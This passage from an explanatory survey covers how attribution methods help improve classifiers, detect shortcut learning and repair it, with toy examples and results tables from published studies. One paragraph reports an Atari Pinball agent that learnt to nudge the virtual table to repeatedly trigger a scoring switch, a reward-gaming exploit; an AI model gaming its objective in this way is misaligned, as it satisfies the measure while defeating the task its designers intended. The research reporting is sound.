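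L = ξ · L_CE(y, p) + λ · L_CE(y, p′)

where y is the correct label. If the model is heading for a wrong answer, the reweighting amplifies the features behind the error, and the loss then penalises them more. Sun and colleagues argue that this keeps the network from specialising too much in its training classes.

The benefit depended on the model. The table shows accuracy in percent with five examples per class, for two standard few-shot designs.

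| Test data | Relation network | With explanations | Cross attention network | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 58.75 | 59.30 | 63.09 | 66.58 |
| Cars | 38.91 | 39.19 | 41.46 | 43.86 |
| Places | 66.47 | 66.90 | 72.94 | 74.91 |
| Plants | 47.40 | 48.09 | 50.45 | 53.25 |

The cross attention network gains 2 to 3.5 points, well beyond the 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.4 points, but the intervals for the relation network overlap on all four data sets. One likely reason is that the relation network has to learn its final classifier, and explanations are not much use while that classifier is still poor. When Sun and colleagues trained models with learnt classifiers on the second prediction alone, training hardly converged, so they kept the ordinary loss as well.

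Adding random noise to the features is a natural comparison because it regularises the model without using explanations. Sun and colleagues tested this on the relation network with one example per class. Averaged over the four data sets, accuracy was 39.1% with neither noise nor explanations, 39.7% with fixed noise, 40.1% with explanations and 40.3% with noise whose distribution the network learns. Learning the noise required data from three further domains, while using explanations did not. Combining explanations with learnt noise gave 41.3%, so the two gains were roughly additive.

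That suggests explanations contribute something that noise does not, although they beat fixed noise by only half a point. The researchers did not try random weights in place of the relevance scores. If those worked as well, the explanation would be unnecessary.

### Pruning by relevance

Pruning removes units or connections from a network to make it smaller and faster. A simple approach is to remove those with the smallest weights. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom and colleagues (2021) instead use relevance propagation. They add up each unit's relevance over a set of reference images and remove the units with the lowest totals.

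The two rules can disagree. In the horse model f = 2a₁ + 3a₂, going by weight removes the horse's shape first, since 2 is less than 3. On ten untagged horses, the relevance totals are 20 for the shape and 0 for the tag, so going by relevance removes the tag. An engineer who is adapting a network can use pictures from the target task as the reference set and keep the units that matter there. (Others use the same property to remove shortcuts that nobody has identified.)

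But the result depends entirely on the reference pictures. With ten tagged horses, the totals are 20 and 30, and the shape unit is removed first because its total is lower. A unit that matters only in rare conditions is also likely to have a low total and be removed.

Average activation also depends on the data, and it takes less computation than relevance. For the tag detector, it is also 0 on untagged horses. Explanations are therefore shown to help only if relevance works better than both activation and weight size. This comparison is best made before any fine-tuning, because retraining can repair some of the damage from a poor choice of units.

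### Weighting the inputs of an existing model

Apicella, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2023) report the largest gain from explanations, but their experiment revealed the correct answers to the classifier. In *Strategies to exploit XAI to improve classification systems*, they computed integrated gradients for every image and set all pixels without a positive attribution to zero. They then fine-tuned and tested the classifier on masked images. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 98.2% on STL10 and from 85.7% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10, both sets of photographs in ten classes.

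They computed each attribution for the correct class, even on the test images. They say openly that this is unrealistic, because nobody knows the correct class of a new image, and that they wanted to learn whether an ideal explanation could help. A small example shows how much the label contributes. Suppose a network computes

horse = 2u − 3v

cat = 3v − 2u

and both features u and v equal 1 in a picture of a horse. The scores are −1 for "horse" and 1 for "cat", so the network is wrong. Gradient times input for the correct class is (2, −3). The mask keeps u and removes v, the scores become 2 and −2, and the network is right. In real use, the engineer would have to take the class that the network predicts. The attributions for "cat" are (−2, 3), so the mask keeps v, and the scores become −3 and 3. The network is now wrong by a wider margin.

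The second strategy in the paper trains an extra network to combine the image and its explanation into a softer mask. This added only about 2 points on STL10 and CIFAR-10, but raised a small classifier's score from 87.3% to 99.9% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The near-perfect score probably means the extra network could infer the label from the explanation.

Apicella and colleagues (2024) propose a way around this. A separate module would learn to predict a compressed explanation from the image alone, and a simple classifier would combine this prediction with the original model's output. The paper contains no experiments. Since the module adds parameters as well as explanations, a fair test would compare it with an equally large module trained directly on the labels.

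Lomuscio, Bajardi and colleagues (2023), in *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop*, show what can happen without the leak. They worked with four tables of data, three of them medical and one about school students. A first model produced SHAP scores for its own outputs, and they multiplied every value in the table by the size of its score:

D₁ = |E₀| ⊙ D₀

D₀ is the original table, E₀ is the table of SHAP scores, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. They trained a new model on the result and repeated the process up to four times. A second variant kept only the K values with the largest scores in each row and replaced the rest with neutral values.

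Repeated weighting barely changed accuracy on two of the data sets and lowered it on the other two. The second variant preserved accuracy better, with a clear loss only on the student data. Ordinary feature selection, which keeps the same few columns for every row, did about as well as either. The method may still be worth using because the new models relied on fewer features, which was the researchers' main aim. According to Apicella and colleagues' 2024 paper, Arslan and colleagues (2022) got better models on tabular data by using SHAP values as input features. But none of these results approaches the 32-point gain on STL10, so the label is the most likely source of that gain.

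### Explanations as evidence for a second model

A second model can also use explanations, leaving the first unchanged, as in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2022). As Lomuscio and colleagues describe it, the second model, called a calibrator, receives an input and its explanation and estimates whether the first model's answer is correct. An engineer who moves a classifier to a new domain could train a calibrator on a few labelled cases, then have a person check the answers it rates as doubtful.

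The horse model shows why attributions might help. No cut-off on its score accepts both kinds of horse and rejects the tagged cat. Trusting the answer "horse" only if the horse's shape has a positive attribution achieves this.

In this tiny model, the raw features a₁ and a₂ would work as well as the attributions, since each attribution is a feature times a constant. Real text or images are far larger than a short summary of the attributions, so a calibrator with few labelled cases may learn faster from the summary. It is therefore more useful to compare this calibrator with one that gets the same labels and some other short summary, such as the model's confidence in each class. The engineer could also use those labels to fine-tune the classifier, which can correct errors that a calibrator can only flag.

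Krishna and colleagues (2023) proposed adding attributions to a language model's prompt. They use a small model, whose gradients require little computation, to identify the words that matter in a few worked examples, then point out those words in the larger model's prompt. Because the attributions describe the small model, they may not be faithful to the larger one and work more like hints.

Such hints can give the language model information it would otherwise lack, particularly if the small model has learned from labelled data for the task. The benefit may then come from the labels, and adding the small model's predictions to the prompt might help just as much. Replacing the highlighted words with random ones from the same examples would show whether the attributions matter or whether any longer prompt would help as much. Language models have also improved a lot since 2023, so gains measured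 then may not carry over to current ones.

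## Finding shortcuts with explanations

Engineers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on examples held out from training. This check misses any shortcut that the held-out data also contain. Most test sets come from splitting one collection at random, so if a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright tag and no other pictures do, roughly the same will be true in both the training and test sets. The flawed model f = 2a₁ + 3a₂ and the sound model f = 2a₁ then both score 100%. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* that cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the results, has the same weakness.

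Held-out accuracy can favour the flawed model, as it did in the newsgroup experiment. If the shape detector misses 10 of 100 horses and 2 of those 10 carry a tag, the sound model recognises 90 horses and the flawed one, which also responds to the tag, recognises 92. An engineer who chooses the more accurate model would then choose the one with the shortcut.

### Clustering attribution maps

The tagged horses come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used it to compare a deep network that they fine-tuned on the benchmark with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses, but relevance propagation gave very different maps for some pictures. The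 network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied on a source tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then edited pictures to check this. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

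Looking at maps one by one takes too long for a large data set. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the maps into groups so that a person only has to inspect a few examples from each. It first computes a relevance map for every picture of a class and shrinks all the maps to the same small size. It then measures how similar each pair of maps is and looks for clusters. In the simplest version of this step, W is the table of similarities, D is a diagonal matrix holding each map's total similarity to the others, and the method computes the eigenvalues of

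L = D − W

The number of eigenvalues near zero equals the number of well-separated groups. For example, six maps in two groups of three, with similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups.

To find differences in the classifier's behaviour, SpRAy clusters the maps instead of the pictures. Two photographs of horses can look almost identical apart from a small tag, yet have completely different maps.

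SpRAy found four strategies that the Fisher vector classifier used on the horse pictures. One detected a horse and rider, and another detected wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two relied on the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The tag probably produced two clusters because its position on the resized map depends on the picture's shape.

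The researchers already knew about the tag from individual maps, so this result only shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is better evidence that it can find unknown ones. The deep network needs square inputs, so the software pads non-square pictures at the edges. Aeroplane pictures mostly have a plain blue background, which made their padding distinctive, and the network had learnt to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy showed unusually distinct clusters for aeroplanes, which led them to the padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

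Sometimes a part of the image that receives no relevance reveals the shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played the Atari game Pinball better than people do. After long training, its maps assigned no relevance to the flippers. The network had learnt to nudge the virtual table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch, which a real machine's tilt mechanism would prevent.

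These are case studies, so they don't measure how often SpRAy misses a shortcut or how many harmless clusters an engineer would have to inspect. Somebody also has to judge whether each cluster reflects a shortcut. That is harder for a hurdle than for a tag, which is clearly irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse.

### Separating strategies within one prediction

SpRAy puts each picture in one cluster, although a classifier may use the horse and the tag together. Chormai and colleagues developed disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) to split a single prediction into several parts. It works on the activations a in one layer of the network. Relevance propagation gives each unit j a relevance Rⱼ, and dividing by the activation gives the relevance per unit of activation, cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. DRSA then divides the activation space into K perpendicular subspaces. If the columns of Uₖ span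 subspace k, its share of the prediction is

Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

The shares add up to the original total, and each has its own heat map over the pixels.

In the horse model, a tagged horse has a = (1, 1) and c = (2, 3). If each feature has its own subspace, the score of 5 splits into 2 for the horse's shape and 3 for the tag. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one subspace gets 5 and the other 0, which mixes the two strategies again. DRSA therefore uses many pictures of the class to search for axes that make every subspace highly relevant on at least some of them. It needs access to the network's internals, but no labels for the strategies.

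Chormai and colleagues tested it on a known shortcut in the image network VGG-16, which uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for the class "carton". When they added such watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from four similar classes, accuracy across the five classes fell from around 82% to 76%.

Chormai and colleagues divided the network's evidence for "carton" into four subspaces, and the heat maps for one of them highlighted the watermark. The relevance of that subspace separated pictures with the watermark from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.909. The AUROC is the probability that a random picture from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so guessing gives 0.5. The best of SpRAy's four clusters reached 0.842. Chormai and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage when a shortcut appears in different places, since SpRAy compares maps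 by location.

This result covers one class in one network, and the researchers knew which watermark to look for. An engineer who didn't know would have to recognise it from the four sets of heat maps. That seems feasible for a watermark, but the AUROC doesn't measure whether an engineer would succeed.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detection

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that their networks could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) trained similar networks and investigated what they had learnt.

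The first data set copied the design of the earlier work. Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and its negative images from an archive of 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on Spanish images and poorly on the other data set, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from the same region.

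The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did not generalise any better, so model size did not explain it. Images from publications might also show more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The external test revealed a problem, and the explanations helped identify it. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources of the positive and negative images.

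A second method trained a pair of networks to make COVID-19-negative images look positive and vice versa. The networks altered the lungs, but also the letters and borders of the images. These alterations usually changed the COVID-19 classifiers' predictions, so the altered features included most of what the classifiers relied on.

The researchers then tested two of these suspected shortcuts directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

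| Change to the image | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 |

An increase of 6.57 multiplies the odds by about 700. As a control, the researchers swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. The marker and shoulder edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they show that changing the marker or shoulder position changes the answer.

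DeGrave and colleagues also warn that external tests can miss shortcuts. In both data sets, networks could predict a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back or back to front. If either feature correlates with COVID-19 in both data sets, a classifier can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease account for only a minority of the COVID-19 classifiers' performance. However, the networks' ability to predict sex and direction does not establish that the classifiers used either feature.

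The external test came first, so the researchers already had good reason to suspect shortcuts. An earlier study had also found that networks could use text on X-rays to detect pneumonia. The researchers were therefore checking a suspicion, which is easier than finding a shortcut without warning.

Later work also looks for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes detectors that each respond to one suspected property of an image, such as its sharpness. If a detector can predict the diagnosis, the data contain that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public data set, but not in three data sets that medical professionals had curated. A heat map would probably not reveal such a shortcut, since sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality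 Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models a year into the pandemic. Its tools check large collections of X-rays before training and pick out a subset of images for a person to review.

### Testing explanations on planted shortcuts

In a real data set, nobody knows how many shortcuts an explanation method has missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted their own in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They used three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. In each task, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

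To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had placed in other classes. They called the model flawed if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the signal. To count as clean, a model had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

They measured how closely each attribution map matched a correct map, which highlights only the planted signal. Their measure, structural similarity, is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for bone age.

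| Comparison with the correct map | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model, image with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Flawed model, image with blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Clean model, image with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works back through the network. All four methods found the tag when the image contained one, but did badly on blur. (A second table in the paper's appendix gives much higher figures for what seems to be the same blur comparison, so the exact values are uncertain. The text consistently describes blur as a failure.)

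The last row of the table shows false alarms, in which the maps partly highlighted the tag even for clean models that did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag in flawed models, but also produced the worst false alarms. An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore needs a further test, such as removing the tag, to conclude that the model uses it.

Concept directions, which the researchers tested with TCAV, gave fewer false alarms. TCAV detected reliance on tags and stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but it didn't detect reliance on blur even with examples. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of flawed and clean models did not differ significantly. Testing only the concepts an engineer already has in mind may therefore miss other shortcuts.

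ACE, which proposes concepts automatically by segmenting images, did not solve the problem. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Influence functions, the third family, rank training images by their effect on a prediction. When a test image contained the planted signal, training images with the same signal ranked near the top more often for flawed models than for clean ones. This worked even for blur, but the engineer must choose a test image that contains the signal and notice what the top training images share. A common quality check for these rankings counts how many top images belong to the correct class. Flawed models scored better on this check than clean ones, because the signal appeared in only one class.

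Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that the engineer already suspects, but don't reliably reveal an unknown one. SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding is a counterexample, though it had two advantages. The pictures contained the shortcut, and it occupied a particular place in them. In the hardest tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the engineer sees only images without the signal. (An engineer who reuses someone else's model may be in exactly this position.)

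### What a trained classifier can detect

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human reader with a classifier. They planted a square, a stripe or random noise in two sets of simple computer-generated images. For each shortcut, they trained 100 flawed models and 100 clean ones. The classifier then learnt to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a flawed or a clean model. It trained on explanations from 70 models of each kind. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind is the explainer divergence score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

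| Images and shortcut | Integrated gradients | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Every score is above 0.5, including those for noise, which covers the whole image. On 3dshapes, the attribution maps gave at least 98% accuracy even for images from unrelated classes that did not contain the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that a person could use.

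They also criticise the similarity measure that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced the explanations with pure noise, the similarity to the correct map was 0.965, compared with 1.000 for perfect explanations. But Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity close to zero between random images. The measure seems to depend heavily on the images and settings, so a score is hard to interpret without a baseline from the same experiment.

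But a better similarity measure would not remove the disagreement, because Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations can contain information about a shortcut, whereas Adebayo and colleagues examine whether an engineer can find it with only one model and no example explanations from clean and flawed models. Suppose clean models give the horse's shape an attribution between 2.1 and 2.3, and flawed models give it between 1.8 and 2.0. Any two of these maps look almost the same, so their similarity is high and a person notices no difference. A classifier trained on many maps from both groups can still separate them perfectly with a cut-off at 2.05.

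The classifier was also trained on explanations from models with the same planted shortcut as the test models. An engineer looking for an unknown shortcut would have no such examples. The classifier may also have learnt to detect some other consistent effect of training on altered images. A more realistic experiment would train it on models with square and stripe shortcuts, then test it on models with a noise shortcut. If that worked on ordinary photographs, engineers could use the classifier to screen models for shortcuts nobody has thought of.

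### Can people spot a flawed model?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, of whom 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

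| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants received no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered their median rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so participants doubted the model but did not reject it. Influence functions also lowered the rating of the clean model to 3, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general. Only participants who saw TCAV and had received a warning rejected the flawed model, with a median rating of 2.

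People did better in the newsgroup experiment, but they had an easier task and could compare two classifiers side by side. Participants in the dog-breed study had to decide whether a single model was good enough, which is closer to the decision people make before deploying a model.

Clinicians might do better on medical images because they know which parts of the body matter. A radiologist would probably question a map that highlights a hospital tag. Medical knowledge would help less with blur, which the maps don't show clearly, and it wouldn't prevent the false alarms on clean models.

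Earlier user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review were also discouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people struggled to spot the mistakes of a model that predicted house prices, even though it was linear and they could see its coefficients. In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), relevance maps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but gave them little help in predicting its answers on new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that attribution maps helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images.

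## Repairing a shortcut once it is known

An engineer who has found the copyright tag could delete every tagged picture and retrain the network. In PASCAL VOC this would throw away about a fifth of the horse pictures, along with everything valid the network could learn from them. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) add in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that retraining can be very expensive. Most repairs therefore keep the pictures and change how the model uses them.

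### Penalising forbidden features

One repair puts the explanation into the training loss. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), a person marks the input features that should not matter. The marks form a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

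Here ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked feature would change the predicted probabilities, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small.

Suppose we apply the penalty directly to the score of the horse model, f = 2a₁ + 3a₂. The tag's coefficient is 3, so the penalty for each marked picture starts at 3² = 9 times the weight λ₁. Reducing the coefficient to 1 cuts the penalty to λ₁. The coefficient shrinks but does not quite reach zero, because using the tag still lowers the classification loss slightly when only horses carry one.

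Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, but that fails here because the validation pictures contain the same shortcut, so accuracy would be highest with no penalty. In their test, an error of a factor of ten in λ₁ made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model to guessing.

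One test of the method used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. When the squares were marked in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same network's level on normal digits.

Marking every image takes a lot of work, but marking only some of them can be enough. On a simpler set of coloured grids, the researchers had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, to make the network switch to a different rule. When they included marked images in every training batch, 50 were enough.

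They also tried the method without any marks supplied in advance. They trained a network, marked the features with the largest gradients, trained a second network with a penalty on those features, and repeated the process to produce several models from which an expert could choose. On the digits, the second network matched normal accuracy, but some later ones began to use the grey squares again.

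A mask only works for a shortcut confined to part of the image. If the shortcut is the brightness of the whole image, the mask covers everything, including valid features. Anders and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a clean attribution map does not guarantee that the network has stopped using the shortcut. Other researchers have shown that a network can be manipulated to produce arbitrary attribution maps while its predictions stay the same.

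### Removing a concept direction

Class artifact compensation, the method that Anders and colleagues propose, works on activations inside the network and so can also handle shortcuts without a location. The engineer estimates the shortcut's concept direction v from example pictures and scales it to length 1. The projective version of the method then replaces the activations a of every new picture with

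h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where z is the average activation over pictures without the shortcut. This fixes the activation along v at its usual shortcut-free value and leaves all perpendicular directions alone. It needs no retraining.

In the horse model, the tag's direction is v = (0, 1), and untagged pictures have a₂ = 0. The projection therefore turns (a₁, a₂) into (a₁, 0), and the score becomes f = 2a₁. The tagged cat's score falls from 3 to 0, while the untagged horse's score stays at 2.

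Anders and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on a strong assumption, namely that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to v. A careless choice of examples is enough to break it. Suppose the engineer estimates v by subtracting the average activations of untagged pictures from those of tagged ones. The tagged pictures all show horses and have activations (1, 1). Only half of the untagged ones show horses, so their average is (0.5, 0). The difference is (0.5, 1), which points partly towards the horse's shape. Projecting out this direction gives

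f = 0.4a₁ − 0.2a₂ + 0.8

An untagged horse now scores 1.2 and a tagged one 1.0, so neither reaches the cut-off of 2. A lower cut-off would still separate horses from cats in this tiny model. But the gap between an untagged horse and an untagged cat has shrunk from 2 to 0.4, and noise in a real network could easily hide a gap that small. Comparing tagged horses only with untagged horses gives the correct direction, (0, 1).

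Better examples do not help if the network represents the shortcut and a valid feature in overlapping directions. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that relies on striped hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing the hurdle direction can also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras. They also found that pale skin and white patches in photographs of skin lesions activated the direction for light reflections.

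Their remedy is to apply the projection only when it seems necessary. The network first processes the picture as usual, and the projection follows only if the predicted class is associated with the shortcut. A stricter rule also requires a detector to find the shortcut in the picture. The table gives accuracy in percent on the skin-lesion data, where the researchers suppressed band-aids, skin-marker ink and reflections.

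| Network and test pictures | No repair | Always project | Depending on class | Depending on class and detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18, reflection added | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 50.3 |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16, reflection added | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet, reflection added | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 63.0 |

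Unconditional projection lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 16 to 34 points, and for two of the networks it also lowers accuracy on pictures with a reflection. The class rule raises all three networks' accuracy on pictures with a reflection. The stricter rule best preserves accuracy on clean pictures but loses most of the repair on VGG16, partly because the detector misses some reflections.

### Penalising the direction instead

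Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, combine the concept direction with the idea of a penalty. They fine-tune the model with an extra loss term,

L = (∇f(a) · v)²

which is the square of the model's sensitivity to the concept. In the horse model it starts at 9, like the penalty on the marked tag. The layers up to the one that contains v have to stay frozen, or the direction would change during training.

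This version should tolerate an inaccurate direction better than projection does, because the model can adjust its other weights. With the faulty direction (0.5, 1), for example, the penalty is zero for f = 4a₁ − 2a₂. The untagged horse then scores 4, the tagged horse 2, the untagged cat 0 and the tagged cat −2, so the old cut-off classifies all four correctly.

The choice of direction affects how well the repair works. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates two sets of activations, but with noisy data this direction may not point from one set to the other. Dreyer and colleagues measured how activations changed when they added a shortcut to an image. In VGG-16, directions from several kinds of linear classifier had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change. A direction based on the covariance between the activations and the shortcut labels had a similarity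 above 0.9, and using it made the repair more effective.

They planted shortcuts in three data sets: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the pixel values of skin-lesion photographs, and a timestamp on ImageNet pictures. The fourth data set, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities, from which the network had learnt by itself that people with visible collars are rarely blonde. Each cell of the table gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean pictures, followed by its accuracy on pictures with the shortcut.

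| Repair | Hand X-rays | Skin lesions | ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Penalty on marked pixels | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| Projection | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| Shortcut added to all classes | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| Penalty on concept direction | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

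The fourth row is the augmentative version of class artifact compensation. It adds the shortcut's direction to the activations of every class during fine-tuning, so the shortcut no longer distinguishes one class from another.

As expected, the pixel penalty had no effect on the brightness shortcut. Projection did well on three data sets but ruined the model on CelebA. The penalty on the concept direction was best or tied for best on pictures with the shortcut on all three networks. Across all 12 combinations of network and data set, it gained 10 to 28 points on those pictures and lost at most 5.5 on clean ones. It lengthened training by about 20% on VGG-16, compared with 73% for the pixel penalty.

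The penalty can also target a single class. A timestamp is irrelevant to recognising a tench (a fish), but similar features help to recognise a digital clock. Penalising the timestamp only for the tench class preserved accuracy on clocks and related classes, whereas projection reduced it.

### Repairs without explanations

All these methods except the pixel penalty need labels that say which pictures contain the shortcut. With such labels, an engineer can also divide the data into groups, such as tagged horses and untagged cats, and repair the model without any explanation. Worst-group optimisation, usually called Group DRO, trains the whole network to minimise the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

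minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Deep feature reweighting takes less computation. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small data set where all groups are equally common. If half of the horses and half of the cats carry tags, the tag doesn't help to tell them apart, so giving it weight in the new last layer would not improve the predictions.

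This repair requires the network to have already learnt the valid features. On Waterbirds, a network trained only on birds in front of their usual backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised this to 94%. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the shortcut. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women can mislead the model. The shortcut in this version of CelebA is the person's sex, because blond men are rare in the data.

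| Data set | Ordinary training | Worst-group optimisation | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

Retraining the last layer raises accuracy on the worst group by 9 to 41 points but lowers average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points. Some of that drop is unavoidable because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

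The methods also differ in how many group labels they need. Worst-group optimisation uses group labels for all the training data, while retraining the last layer uses them only for the smaller validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that most methods said to train without group labels still use a group-labelled validation set to choose their settings.

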